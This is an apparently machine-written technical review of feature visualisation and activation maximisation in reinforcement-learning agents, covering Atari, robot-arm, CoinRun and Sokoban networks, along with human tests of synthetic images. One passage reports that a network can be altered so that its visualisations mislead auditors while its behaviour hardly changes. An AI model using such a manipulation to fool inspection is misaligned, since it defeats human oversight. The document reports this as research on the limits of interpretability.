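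Activation maximisation returns the same picture as the weights when it targets a single filter position before the ReLU and the image norm is fixed. The procedure that Dai and colleagues used clamps and blurs the image, which makes the two differ. Clamping gives the Sobel kernel's best patch a plain black left column and a plain white right column. The middle column has no effect on the response, so it keeps the noise the search started with. Blurring can hide a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, even though it would be obvious in the weights.

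A picture of a filter's weights does not show its bias. The Sobel filter's picture is the same whether its bias is −3 or −4, but at −3 the filter responds only to vertical edges whose contrast exceeds three quarters of the full range, and at −4 it never responds.

### Edge detectors in Atari agents

Such and colleagues examined first-layer weights across games and training algorithms to see whether Atari agents also learn the Gabor-like filters found in image classifiers. The gradient-based algorithms sometimes produced edge-like filters, but these never seemed as crisp as those in image classifiers. The researchers also synthesised images for the first three first-layer filters of a DQN and a Rainbow network trained on Seaquest. Like the weights, these images looked like edge detectors.

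In games where the gradient-based agents beat random play, their filters often had a regular spatial pattern. In Venture, where DQN and A2C often failed to learn, their filters looked more like random numbers, consistently across runs. The two evolutionary algorithms produced less regular filters even where their scores were competitive. Such and colleagues judged this regularity by eye and published example filters from only two games, Seaquest and Venture, so the contrast is clear but qualitative.

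A first-layer filter commonly has a similar pattern in its weight grids for all four input frames. Such and colleagues found that in the DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C agents, the weights were largest for the current frame and smaller for earlier ones. They suggest that the current observation has more influence on the reward gradients. The evolved agents did not show this trend. The evolution strategy penalised large weights, so this kind of penalty cannot by itself explain why weights on past frames shrink under gradient training.

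The size of an agent's first-layer weights on earlier frames seems to reflect how much it uses the past. Such and colleagues ranked all 55 games by how large DQN's weights on the three earlier frames were relative to those on the current one. An earlier study had used information theory to identify eight games in which DQN relies on memory. Among the games both studies covered, three of those eight ranked in the top four and six in the top twelve.

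Dataset examples link such filters to events in the game. The location anchor in Seaquest, a filter that responds most strongly at one fixed place on the screen, belonged to a Rainbow agent. Such and colleagues report that some first-layer filters of this kind detect the edges of the screen, which never move. Another first-layer filter in the same agent responded to blinking objects. In Seaquest, both the oxygen meter and the submarine can blink when oxygen is low, so this filter could give later layers information about a danger specific to the game.

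A filter can detect blinking because it receives several frames at once. Suppose its weights are +1 throughout the current frame and −1 throughout the previous one. A bright object that stays still cancels out, whereas one that has just appeared produces a positive response. A filter with the same edge pattern and the same sign in all four frames responds best to an edge that has not moved.

### Robot arms and CoinRun

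Using activation maximisation, Dai and colleagues found edge detectors in the first layers of their Fetch and Jaco agents, and described this as consistent with the Atari results. The directions and colours in the images support a loose description of the filters as edge-like, but we can't use the images to compare the filters' crispness with that of the Atari filters, because the blurring in the procedure softens every image.

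"Understanding RL Vision", by contrast, suggests that its CoinRun agent's low-level features are mostly memorised colour configurations that detect the game's few visual patterns. Yet the first layer was the only one for which activation maximisation gave images comparable to those from an image classifier. Both can be true because a filter's picture does not show how general the filter is. The Sobel filter with a bias of zero responds to any vertical edge from dark to light. With a bias of −3, it responds only to very strong edges, and in a game with few colours, only one pair of neighbouring colours might have enough contrast. The filter would then detect only that pair, while still looking like a general edge detector.

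### Scene, task or training algorithm

Such and colleagues suggested that Atari filters are less crisp because the games lack the visual complexity of natural images. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) offers some support from VPT, a 250-million-parameter agent that plays the visually richer, three-dimensional game Minecraft. Activation maximisation of VPT's first layer produced edges, simple textures and colours. But VPT's training also differed from that of the Atari agents, because it first learned to imitate 70,000 hours of human play and only later trained by reward.

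Other evidence suggests that complex images are neither sufficient nor necessary for edge detectors to form. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a network left at its random starting weights. The first-layer filters were patches of opposed colours, not oriented edges. A score for how strongly a single spatial frequency dominates a filter averaged 1.99 after ordinary gradient training and 1.73 without training, a small difference compared with the variation among filters. By contrast, Dai and colleagues found edge-like filters in agents that had seen only a plain simulated table or floor, a robot and a ball. Their comparison of randomised with ordinary visuals is the closest to a direct test, because it keeps the robot, task and algorithm the same. It favours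 visual variety, since the randomised agents' first-layer images were more edge-like.

A second possibility is that an agent develops only the vision its task requires. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents to find food and avoid poison on a simulated grassy field. The field stayed the same across versions of the task, but the food and poison looked different. A network with linear activation functions survived reasonably well when they were red and blue apples, but did poorly when they were striped patches, handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. With the photographs, agents with memory also lived longer when their convolutional layers had more channels. These results do not fully separate the two explanations, because they concern survival rather than the appearance of filters, and because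 the objects became more complicated along with the task. The CoinRun researchers retrained their agent with randomly generated sprites to add visual variety, but the synthetic images did not improve, and they similarly concluded that the game can be solved with simple visual shortcuts.

The training algorithm has the best direct evidence, because Such and colleagues used the same games and the same convolutional design for all seven algorithms. The calculation behind gradient training offers a likely reason for the difference. For one grid of a filter's weights, the gradient of the training objective $J$ is

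$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w(m,n)} = \sum_{i,j} \delta(i,j)\; x(si+m,\ sj+n)$$

where $\delta(i,j)$ is how fast $J$ would rise if the filter's weighted sum at position $(i,j)$ rose slightly, $x$ is a pixel value and $s$ is the stride. Two neighbouring weights have the same $\delta$ values in their gradients and differ only in which pixels they multiply. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so neighbouring weights receive similar updates, and smooth light and dark areas build up in the filter.

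A genetic algorithm randomly changes each weight independently, so nothing pushes neighbouring weights in the same direction, and irregularities survive unless they lower the score. An evolution strategy comes closer to following a gradient because it combines the results of many randomly altered networks, but its updates still contain independent noise for every weight. Similar reasoning may explain the Venture filters, since an agent that rarely finds a reward has updates that carry little useful information, and its filters keep much of their random starting pattern.

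Gradient training by reward does not seem to be a handicap in itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a three-dimensional game and used their activations to predict brain responses. The agents predicted responses in early visual areas such as V1, which contains many edge-selective cells, about as well as a network trained on labelled images. This is weak evidence for learned edge detectors, because in the CIFAR-10 comparison the untrained network matched human V1 responses better than the gradient-trained one did.

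### Edge detectors and competence

The evolved agents show that an agent can earn a competitive score without regular first-layer filters, although a competitive score can still come from poor play. In Seaquest, every run of A2C and of the two evolutionary algorithms settled on the same poor strategy of diving to the bottom and shooting fish until the submarine's oxygen ran out. The agents behaved alike even though A2C's filters had visible spatial structure in this game and the evolved filters were less regular. The value-based agents, whose filters were also structured, learned more sophisticated behaviour.

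Dai and colleagues also observed that agents can perform well with unstructured filters, although under gradient training filters tend to become more structured as performance improves. Random-looking filters are therefore a reason to suspect that a gradient-trained agent has learned little, but not a reason to suspect this of an evolved agent.

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave Atari agents three convolutional layers with random weights, froze them, and trained only the layers above. The convolutional layers had the same design as those in Such and colleagues' collection. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, three agents with frozen filters and the same training settings scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7, while the best agents with trained filters scored about 20.5. In Breakout, three agents with frozen filters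 scored 221, 303 and 351, compared with 388 for one with trained filters.

Random filters still preserve information about position. When the ball passes under a random filter, the weighted sum there changes, and the change moves across the channel with the ball. With 3,136 such outputs, the trained layers can learn which combinations indicate where the ball is, even if no single filter detects an edge.

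The agents were less reliable and took longer to train. The Breakout scores came from a version of the game that always carries out the chosen action. When the game instead repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, the three scores fell to 130, 26 and 26, while the agent with trained filters still scored 298. Unlike the other three, that agent had trained with such repeats, but agents with frozen filters that trained with gradually more frequent repeats still reached only 49 to 63.

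In a follow-up, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Norton calculated that the Pong agents with frozen filters needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as one with trained filters to reach an average score of zero. After Norton subtracted the average screen from every observation, agents with frozen filters learned Pong about as fast as agents with trained filters did on ordinary screens, so much of the delay had little to do with missing edge detectors. In Breakout, a gap of at least 200 points in average training score remained, so trained filters evidently provide something there that random ones do not.

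The gap between random and trained filters can also be large with natural images. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) tested a model with a frozen random image encoder on tasks about the category, identity and position of objects. The model barely learned the tasks, reaching 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 77 per cent with a pretrained encoder. Finding a ball on a plain screen is much easier with random filters than recognising a photographed object.

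Edge detectors also don't guarantee good performance. All groups of Fetch agents had done almost perfectly before Dai and colleagues moved the robot's camera by 20 centimetres, but afterwards none reached more than about 15 per cent of the targets on average. A convolutional filter works equally well anywhere in the image, so the failure more likely came from the later layers, which had learned to convert positions in the original view into movements.

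Features that suit recognition may not suit control either. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that agents starting from general-purpose pretrained image encoders often learned no better than agents whose encoders were trained from scratch. Their own pretraining method, which teaches the encoder how each action changes the expected return, did help. With PPO, it raised the average success rate on a set of simulated robot tasks from 86.4 to 96.8 per cent.

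## What later layers and outputs respond to

Because a second-layer filter combines first-layer channels, it can respond to arrangements of edges and colours over a larger part of the frame. Suppose one first-layer channel in the robot network outputs 1 at the left side of a red object and another outputs 1 at the right side. A second-layer filter has a bias of −1 and two weights of 1, one for the left-side channel at the left end of its middle row and one for the right-side channel at the right end. All its other weights are 0. One side alone gives a total of 0, and both together give 1. The two ends of the row are 16 pixels apart in the frame, so the filter responds to red objects about that wide.

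A third layer can combine parts of objects in the same way, so researchers expect images from later layers to show larger and more recognisable structures. Results from image classifiers mostly match this expectation. Zhu and Cangelosi got edge-like patterns from the early layers of MobileNet, and coherent shapes and parts of objects from the deeper layers of a different classifier, ResNet50V2. But the receptive field only sets the maximum size of the pattern a filter can respond to. A second-layer filter whose large weights all lie at its central position still depends on a single 8-pixel patch.

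### Red patches and colour gradients in the robot arms

The second-layer images from Dai and colleagues' agents contain larger patterns than the first-layer ones, and many feature red, the colour of the target. Some images from agents trained with randomised visuals resemble the target, with a red centre surrounded by blue-green. Both robots' agents produced such images, but only the Jaco's simulator has a green floor, so the researchers concluded that the blue-green was probably not a response to the floor.

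The surround may be blue-green because the filter has negative weights for red there, since white light without red is blue-green. If the filter also has positive weights for red in the middle, red in the surround lowers its response, so it responds more to a small red patch than to a large red area. This would help an agent locate a ball.

All the Jaco agents also had second-layer filters whose images change gradually from one colour to another. Dai and colleagues took this as a sign that the Jaco task requires more complex vision than the Fetch task. However, they describe some second-layer filters in one of the Jaco agents as responding to no particular pattern.

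### Third-layer filters in Atari agents

Such and colleagues synthesised images for the first four filters in the third and last convolutional layer of a DQN and a Rainbow network trained on Seaquest. The images seemed to show particular styles of object, combinations of objects, and blinking. In the image for Rainbow's first filter, objects blink from one of the four input frames to the next. The real patches that activated this filter most were more specific, showing the submarine blinking and about to explode for lack of oxygen. The image for Rainbow's third filter was hard to interpret, but the real patches that activated that filter most showed the submarine approaching the surface.

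For Pong, the third-layer images contained vertical lines and small objects that looked like balls. The lines could represent paddles, which are short vertical bars, but a filter that responds to any vertical edge would also produce lines. The researchers wanted further checks before accepting the resemblance.

Their clearest object detector is a third-layer filter in an Ape-X agent. In a video of the agent playing Seaquest, this filter was the brightest in its layer, and its activation moved with the submarine. The patches that activated it most also contained the submarine, but alone they would be weak evidence. Each patch covers about 18 per cent of the frame, and the submarine is on screen for most of the game, so some patches would contain it by chance. The filter's tracking of the submarine is stronger evidence.

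Such and colleagues made no synthetic images for Ape-X agents, so these patches can't be compared with a synthetic image of the submarine filter. They found no equivalent filter in the agents trained by the two evolutionary algorithms, whose activations seemed to spread the information over many units.

### Images for policy and value outputs

Units above the convolutional layers have a separate weight for every position, so an image that maximises a unit's activation can contain different things in different parts of the frame. The image for one such unit in a Rainbow network trained on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, seemed to show the lanes.

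In Seaquest, Such and colleagues generated an image for the first output of a Rainbow network that showed a recognisable submarine and seabed. Images that maximised or minimised DQN's outputs were unreadable. DQN has one output per action, which estimates the return. Rainbow divides the possible returns into intervals and outputs a probability for each, so its first output is the probability of a very low return. Its image may be clearer because a disastrous outcome corresponds to a fairly specific scene, whereas many different scenes can lead to the same average return. This explanation is a guess, since it is based on only one network of each type.

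Dai and colleagues maximised the value output of each robot agent and, for each of its actions, the output for the largest positive movement. The resulting images had structure on the scale of the whole frame but were largely uninterpretable. Red dominated the images from the Fetch agents trained with ordinary visuals.

Suppose a simplified value output adds up the redness at every position, giving more weight to positions the arm can reach quickly. In a training frame, only the target is red, so the sum indicates how soon the arm will reach it. Gradient ascent can redden every position with a positive weight, producing a red field, even though the agent has only seen one target at a time.

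The researchers report that strong visual patterns appeared for only the first and third of the Fetch's actuators, which they identify as the rotating base and the elbow, the most important joints for reaching. That identification conflicts with their description of the robots, in which the Fetch's three actions move its gripper in three directions and only the Jaco's actions control joints. They may have meant the Jaco.

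In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) applied activation maximisation to the outputs of an Atari DQN agent. They tried blurring, a total-variation penalty, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, but none of these produced anything like a game frame. They thought the agent's features were not complex enough to reconstruct one.

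The researchers then trained a generative model on 10,000 frames from the agent's play and searched only the images that this model could produce. The results looked like real frames, and some revealed faults in the agents. In Seaquest, images that maximised the value of any given action often showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, even when the action was not moving up. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and when the researchers watched it play, they found that it died mainly from suffocation.

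A generator can also leave out details that matter to the agent. Rupprecht and colleagues measured this by letting agents play from the generator's reconstructions instead of the real frames. In Pong the average score stayed at 14, but in Q*bert it fell from 64 to 31.

### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

The CoinRun researchers compared their agent with GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on photographs. For both networks, they used the same basic procedure of maximising the activation at the centre of a channel and applying jitter between steps. The results were comparable only in the first layer. In the third of the agent's five convolutional layers, the procedure produced what they called "featureless clouds of color". Filters in this layer have receptive fields about 24 pixels wide, as large as those of second-layer filters in the robot network, so a small receptive field does not explain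 the failure.

The researchers tried several remedies:

| Change | Reason for trying it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More jitter, and less | Shifting the image favours patterns that do not depend on exact alignment | No noticeable improvement |
| A penalty on first-layer activations | The middle of the images tended towards extreme colours | A smaller area of extreme colour, but no clearer features |
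| A "caricature" objective, which exaggerates the activations of a real frame | It is often among the easiest forms of the method to get working | No noticeable improvement |
| Maximising combinations of channels | One feature may involve several channels | No noticeable improvement |

An extreme colour here has red, green and blue each at their minimum or maximum, such as pure yellow or black. The researchers considered rotation and scaling less suitable for CoinRun because the game always appears upright and at the same size. Retraining the agent with more varied visuals did not help either.

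The researchers attribute the failure to visual shortcuts the game allows, such as recognising an object from a small pattern of pixels. A network that relies on such shortcuts works on game frames but can respond unpredictably to the far larger set of images that gradient ascent explores.

A filter that relies on a shortcut could produce a cloud. For example, in a game where only coins are yellow, a filter could detect them by adding the red and green values across its receptive field and subtracting the blue ones. Within the allowed range of pixel values, the image that activates it most is solid yellow, one of the extreme colours. The filter finds coins reliably without detecting their outlines, so its best image has no outline. The researchers say it is still an open question why the real images drifted towards extreme colours.

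The agent's mistakes fit the shortcut explanation. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background lay next to a wall, and the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level rose from 95 to 98 per cent, apparently because the network misidentified the shape as a coin. In another, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching grey-blue character as a buzzsaw.

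*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides evidence of a similar shortcut in maze-navigating agents that chose between a yellow gem and a red line. Some agents seemed to choose by shape, but their choices correlated with their preference between a green line and a red line, which have the same shape. The apparent preference for shape came from which colour channel the agent happened to use to detect its goal.

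Shortcuts in the early layers could also spoil the images for later layers. The gradient for a third-layer filter passes back through the first two layers, which in CoinRun seem to contain mostly memorised colour configurations. Even if the filter responds to a whole object, the search must build its image from those configurations.

### Finding objects with matrix factorisation

The CoinRun researchers had more success with real frames, even in the layer that had produced only clouds. They combined dataset examples with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a way of describing many measurements as sums of a few recurring patterns. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same technique for image models. For the CoinRun agent, it worked as follows:

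1. Collect a few thousand frames from the agent's play, spaced well apart.
2. Run each frame through the network and write down the layer's 32 activations at every position. Each position in each frame becomes one row of a large table $A$, with a column for each channel.
3. Choose a small number of patterns, and find the patterns $W$ and amounts $U$ that best reproduce the table, with no negative numbers in either: $A \approx UW^{\top}$.
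4. For each pattern, find the frames and positions where its amount is largest, and cut out the corresponding patches.
5. Look at the patches and give the pattern a name.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a layer has three channels. One pattern consists of 2 units of channel 1 and 1 unit of channel 2, and another consists of 1 unit of channel 3.

| What is at the position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Amount of first pattern | Amount of second pattern |
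|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brighter coin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Coin beside a buzzsaw | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The two patterns reproduce all four rows exactly. The factorisation uses only the numbers in the channel columns, and a person names the patterns afterwards by looking at the patches. Because no number can be negative, patterns can only add to one another. Without this restriction, a large amount of one pattern could cancel part of another, making both harder to interpret. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they suit the method.

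Some of the 16 patterns the researchers found matched coins, buzzsaws and characters moving right. Others matched walls, steps, the ends of platforms, the corners of boxes and the edges of the screen. The researchers then applied NMF to attributions, which estimate how much each activation raised or lowered the value output. Using attributions favours features that matter to the agent over those that are merely active. When the researchers reduced the number of patterns to four, these matched buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Later edits to the network supported the labels for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies.

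Most of the patterns found by NMF consisted almost entirely of one channel, so individual filters in this layer do distinguish objects. These patterns are the "combinations of channels" in the table of remedies, and gradient ascent turned them into clouds as well. The contrast therefore comes from how each method produces its pictures, because real patches contain complete coins and buzzsaws whether or not the filter uses their outlines.

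For the same reason, labels based on the strongest patches can be too narrow. The researchers labelled one pattern "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All of its strongest patches contained buzzsaws, but during play it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

### Features that depend on position

A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, but the fully connected layers above can weight its response differently in different parts of the frame. This is useful in CoinRun because the character is always in the centre and the squares that encode its speed are always in the top left corner. One filter can therefore help the network read the speed in that corner and detect an unrelated object elsewhere.

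An ordinary search for the strongest patches can miss a second object that a feature responds to. If the feature responds slightly more to coins than to a speed square, all the top-ranked patches may show coins. The researchers therefore searched each position separately. They found the frame with the strongest response at that position and placed its patch at the same position in a new picture, limiting how often they reused a frame.

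The visualisation of the coin feature showed a strong response to the horizontal speed square when it was white. A white square means that the character is running right at full speed. The hypothetical yellow detector would also respond to white, but half as strongly as to yellow, because white has full red, green and blue. The left half of the picture was mostly blank because coins never appear on that side of the frame.

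### When edges lead to objects

In policy networks, the progression from edges to objects depends on what the task requires the network to distinguish. It is clearest in the robot-arm networks and a few Atari filters, where the images for later layers contain larger structures that resemble things in the scene. A network can detect an object without first building up its shape from edges if colour or a few pixels are enough to identify it.

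*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent that plays Heist, a maze game with coloured keys and a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers and follows the CoinRun design. In the first layer, five channels each identified the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. In later layers, the same channels responded to every kind of key and to the gem, and their level of activation indicated which one the agent was pursuing. Sparse autoencoders did not separate these responses into one feature per object. The detailed results come mostly from one saved copy of one network, so other agents may handle several goals differently.

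When an agent has a single goal, channels dedicated to detecting it can still be found much deeper in the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent with 15 convolutional layers that had learned to find cheese in a maze. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. They identified these channels by moving the cheese around real mazes and watching the activations. They then replaced the channels' activations with ones from other mazes. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent if it was in the same place.

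Even when a network detects objects, its later layers do not necessarily contain more detailed pictures of them. In the last convolutional layers of a network that plays CoinRun, the features seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways the researchers could not decipher. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) learned more about a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its first two layers have no ReLU, so the researchers could multiply their weights with those of the next layer to get single 9-by-9 filters that act directly on the pixels. These filters already respond to the agent, boxes and targets.

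The three recurrent layers that follow have 96 channels in all. Only 8 mainly represent where objects are, while 59 represent the future path of the agent or a box, 8 represent the agent's next move, and 21 have no clear meaning. A path channel for pushes to the right is active at a square if the network plans to push a box right from there, even if the box has not yet arrived. The channel can therefore be active at an empty square in one puzzle and inactive at the same square in another, so a picture of the square alone cannot show what the channel represents.

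## Whether the images show how filters respond to real frames

The main objection to activation maximisation is that the optimised image lies outside the network's training data, so a filter's extreme response to it may reveal little about how the filter responds to ordinary frames. Most ordinary frames excite the filter moderately or not at all, and training fitted its weights to those frames without controlling its response to other images. CoinRun illustrates the risk, since the optimised images were clouds of colour even though the same layer distinguished coins from buzzsaws in real frames.

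### How synthetic images pass through a network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this objection on GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes*. They reasoned that a good synthetic image of a cat should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They studied the output units because each is known to stand for one class of object.

For each of ten randomly chosen classes, the researchers generated ten synthetic images. They also took photographs that the network classified correctly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then compared pairs of images at each layer using Spearman's rank correlation, $r$. It is 1 if two images rank the layer's activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Because even unrelated photographs have something in common, they rescaled the result:

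$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{synthetic}}$ compares synthetic images with photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs within a class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs from different classes. Suppose that for cats the three correlations at some layer are 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20. The similarity is then 0.1, so the synthetic images of cats are barely closer to photographs of cats than photographs of other classes, such as aeroplanes, are.

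The similarity stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Some rise near the output is expected because the search directly maximised an output unit. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

Ordinary unfamiliarity does not explain why the synthetic images failed. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more sets of photographs, one of which contained only kinds of object absent from ImageNet. Even in that set, the network processed two photographs of the same kind of object much more similarly than it processed a synthetic image and a photograph, except in the last few layers.

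Low similarity in the earliest layers is not a serious fault, because a synthetic image can reasonably differ from photographs in fine detail. It is harder to excuse in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. An image could also pass the check and still be misleading about what the unit detects. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the synthetic image for a unit that detects grass could show a cow on grass, and it would pass.

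Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the synthetic images made from it are misleading, while its behaviour on ordinary images hardly changes. This makes such images an unsuitable basis for an outside audit.

### What the best image can guarantee

A better search would not remove the difficulty, because even the true maximum leaves most of a function undetermined. Geirhos and colleagues proved this for a unit $f$ that maps an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 to an activation. They assumed that a researcher knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The researcher then uses some rule $D$ to predict the activation for every other image.

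One rule is always to predict the midpoint between the two known activations, which can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem establishes that no rule can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For every rule and every network $f$, there is another network $f'$ with the same best image, worst image and extreme activations, for which

$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

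An example with one pixel illustrates the idea behind the proof. One unit's activation stays at 0 until the pixel reaches half brightness, then rises steadily to 1. A second unit's activation rises steadily to 1 by half brightness and stays there. Both units give 0 for black and 1 for white, but at half brightness the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Any single prediction for that brightness is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A small ReLU network can compute either function.

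Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What the researcher knows about the function | Can the images guarantee a close prediction? | Can they guarantee telling whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces, or never changes direction | No | No |
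| It is convex (it curves upwards like a bowl) | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if that rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that the images won't mislead, but they do not show how often training produces a network whose images do. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The argument also applies to dataset examples, since two functions can agree on the five real images that activate a filter most strongly and differ on the rest. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer real images to synthetic ones, and comparing the two requires experiments.

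### Whether the images help people predict a response

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict what else will activate that unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly and one very weakly, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. To guide them, they had either synthetic or real reference images for the channel. The synthetic images maximised the average activation over the whole channel, as Dai and colleagues' filter images do.

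Synthetic images helped participants, but less than real images did. With real images, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and with more confidence. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Channels that researchers had hand-picked for their clear images gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

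One defence of synthetic images is that they separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with 323 crowdworkers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye, and not to the whole face, should do well.

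| Test | Synthetic reference images | Real reference images | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 participants, 18 reference images | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| The same test with 23 participants | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| The same 23 participants, one reference image | About 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered patches, nine reference images | About 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

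Guessing gives 50 per cent in every row. In the covered-patch test, synthetic images had no clear advantage over real ones, and neither improved accuracy much. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent without any reference images. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness among the crowdworkers probably doesn't explain the low scores.

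Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the first test to nine networks and 767 units, collecting more than 130,000 responses. Real images helped participants more than synthetic ones in every network where they tested both. For two of the networks, they then made the task slightly harder by having participants judge photographs at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which are still unusually strong, instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. This is the most direct human evidence for the objection, because it suggests that synthetic images help people recognise a unit's most extreme inputs and little else. But accuracy with real images also dropped sharply, so a few top-ranked patches are not a good guide to ordinary responses either.

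These tests arguably favour real images, since the photographs participants had to judge were also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how a network handles real inputs. That reply is convincing for a game-playing agent that will only see game frames, but less complete for a robot, which may leave the simulator and encounter frames unlike any in its training.

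### Replies in defence of the method

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend synthetic images for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming those hypotheses. They advise combining the images with other methods, such as dataset examples. The human tests support this modest role, as the 82 per cent score is far above chance.

Evidence also comes from cases where researchers have some independent idea of the right answer. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes synthetic images for directions in a network's activations that correspond to concepts such as "car" and "horse". The images were sometimes hard to interpret, but they contained exaggerated features of the concepts and agreed with the real examples. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies activation maximisation to models that predict activity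 in the human visual system. Researchers showed some of the resulting images to people in a brain scanner and found that the images could be used to influence the measured responses.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, worked with a similar model but tested only its predictions. The procedure produced small oriented edges for a region that responds to edges, and eyes, noses and mouths for a region that responds to faces. For a region that responds to scenes, it produced only parallel lines. Each region yielded the same kind of pattern from all five random starts, which suggests that the patterns did not come from the starting noise.

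But the same experiments show how extreme such images are. The best image for the face region had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The clearest face came from a run that did not reach the highest activation, so activation is a poor guide to which image a person will find easiest to read. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by eye from several runs. This works when the region's function is already known, but it is risky for an unfamiliar filter, because a researcher who expects to find a ball will tend to choose the image that looks most like one. Publishing the images from all the runs would avoid this problem.

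Better constraints may bring the images closer to real inputs. Bladon and Bent got almost the same activation for the face region from grey images as from colour ones, without the fine coloured texture that the colour search added. Restricting the search to grey would not help with Atari agents, whose frames are already grey, and it would remove the red that matters for the robot arms.

*VITAL*, which matches a synthetic image's activations to those of real images, shows how much constraints can matter. ResNet50, an image classifier, assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29 and 21 per cent for two older methods. Both older methods had directly maximised the score for that class, but this does not stop other scores from rising further. A separate model also recognised the intended class in 67 per cent of VITAL's images, close to the 69 per cent it achieved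 on real photographs. However, VITAL relies more on the real images, which can bring back the confusion between a feature and its usual surroundings. It reduces this confusion by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit.

Zhou and colleagues argue that regularisers cannot fully solve the problem as long as the procedure returns a single best image. An analogy is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. In the same way, the image with the highest score can be quite unlike the images that normally activate a feature. Their diffusion method instead aims to draw images with a probability proportional to

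$$p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how probable the image is among natural images, $s(x)$ is the feature's activation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high activations. They acknowledge that this preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the network does use. In a game-playing agent that recognises objects from a few pixels, such patterns may be exactly what a researcher needs to see.

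### What carries over to small policy networks

All these results come from image classifiers, other general vision models, or models of brain activity, so the accuracy figures and the depth at which GoogLeNet's similarity rises may not hold for a policy network with two to five convolutional layers. The theorem still applies, because it covers neural networks in general.

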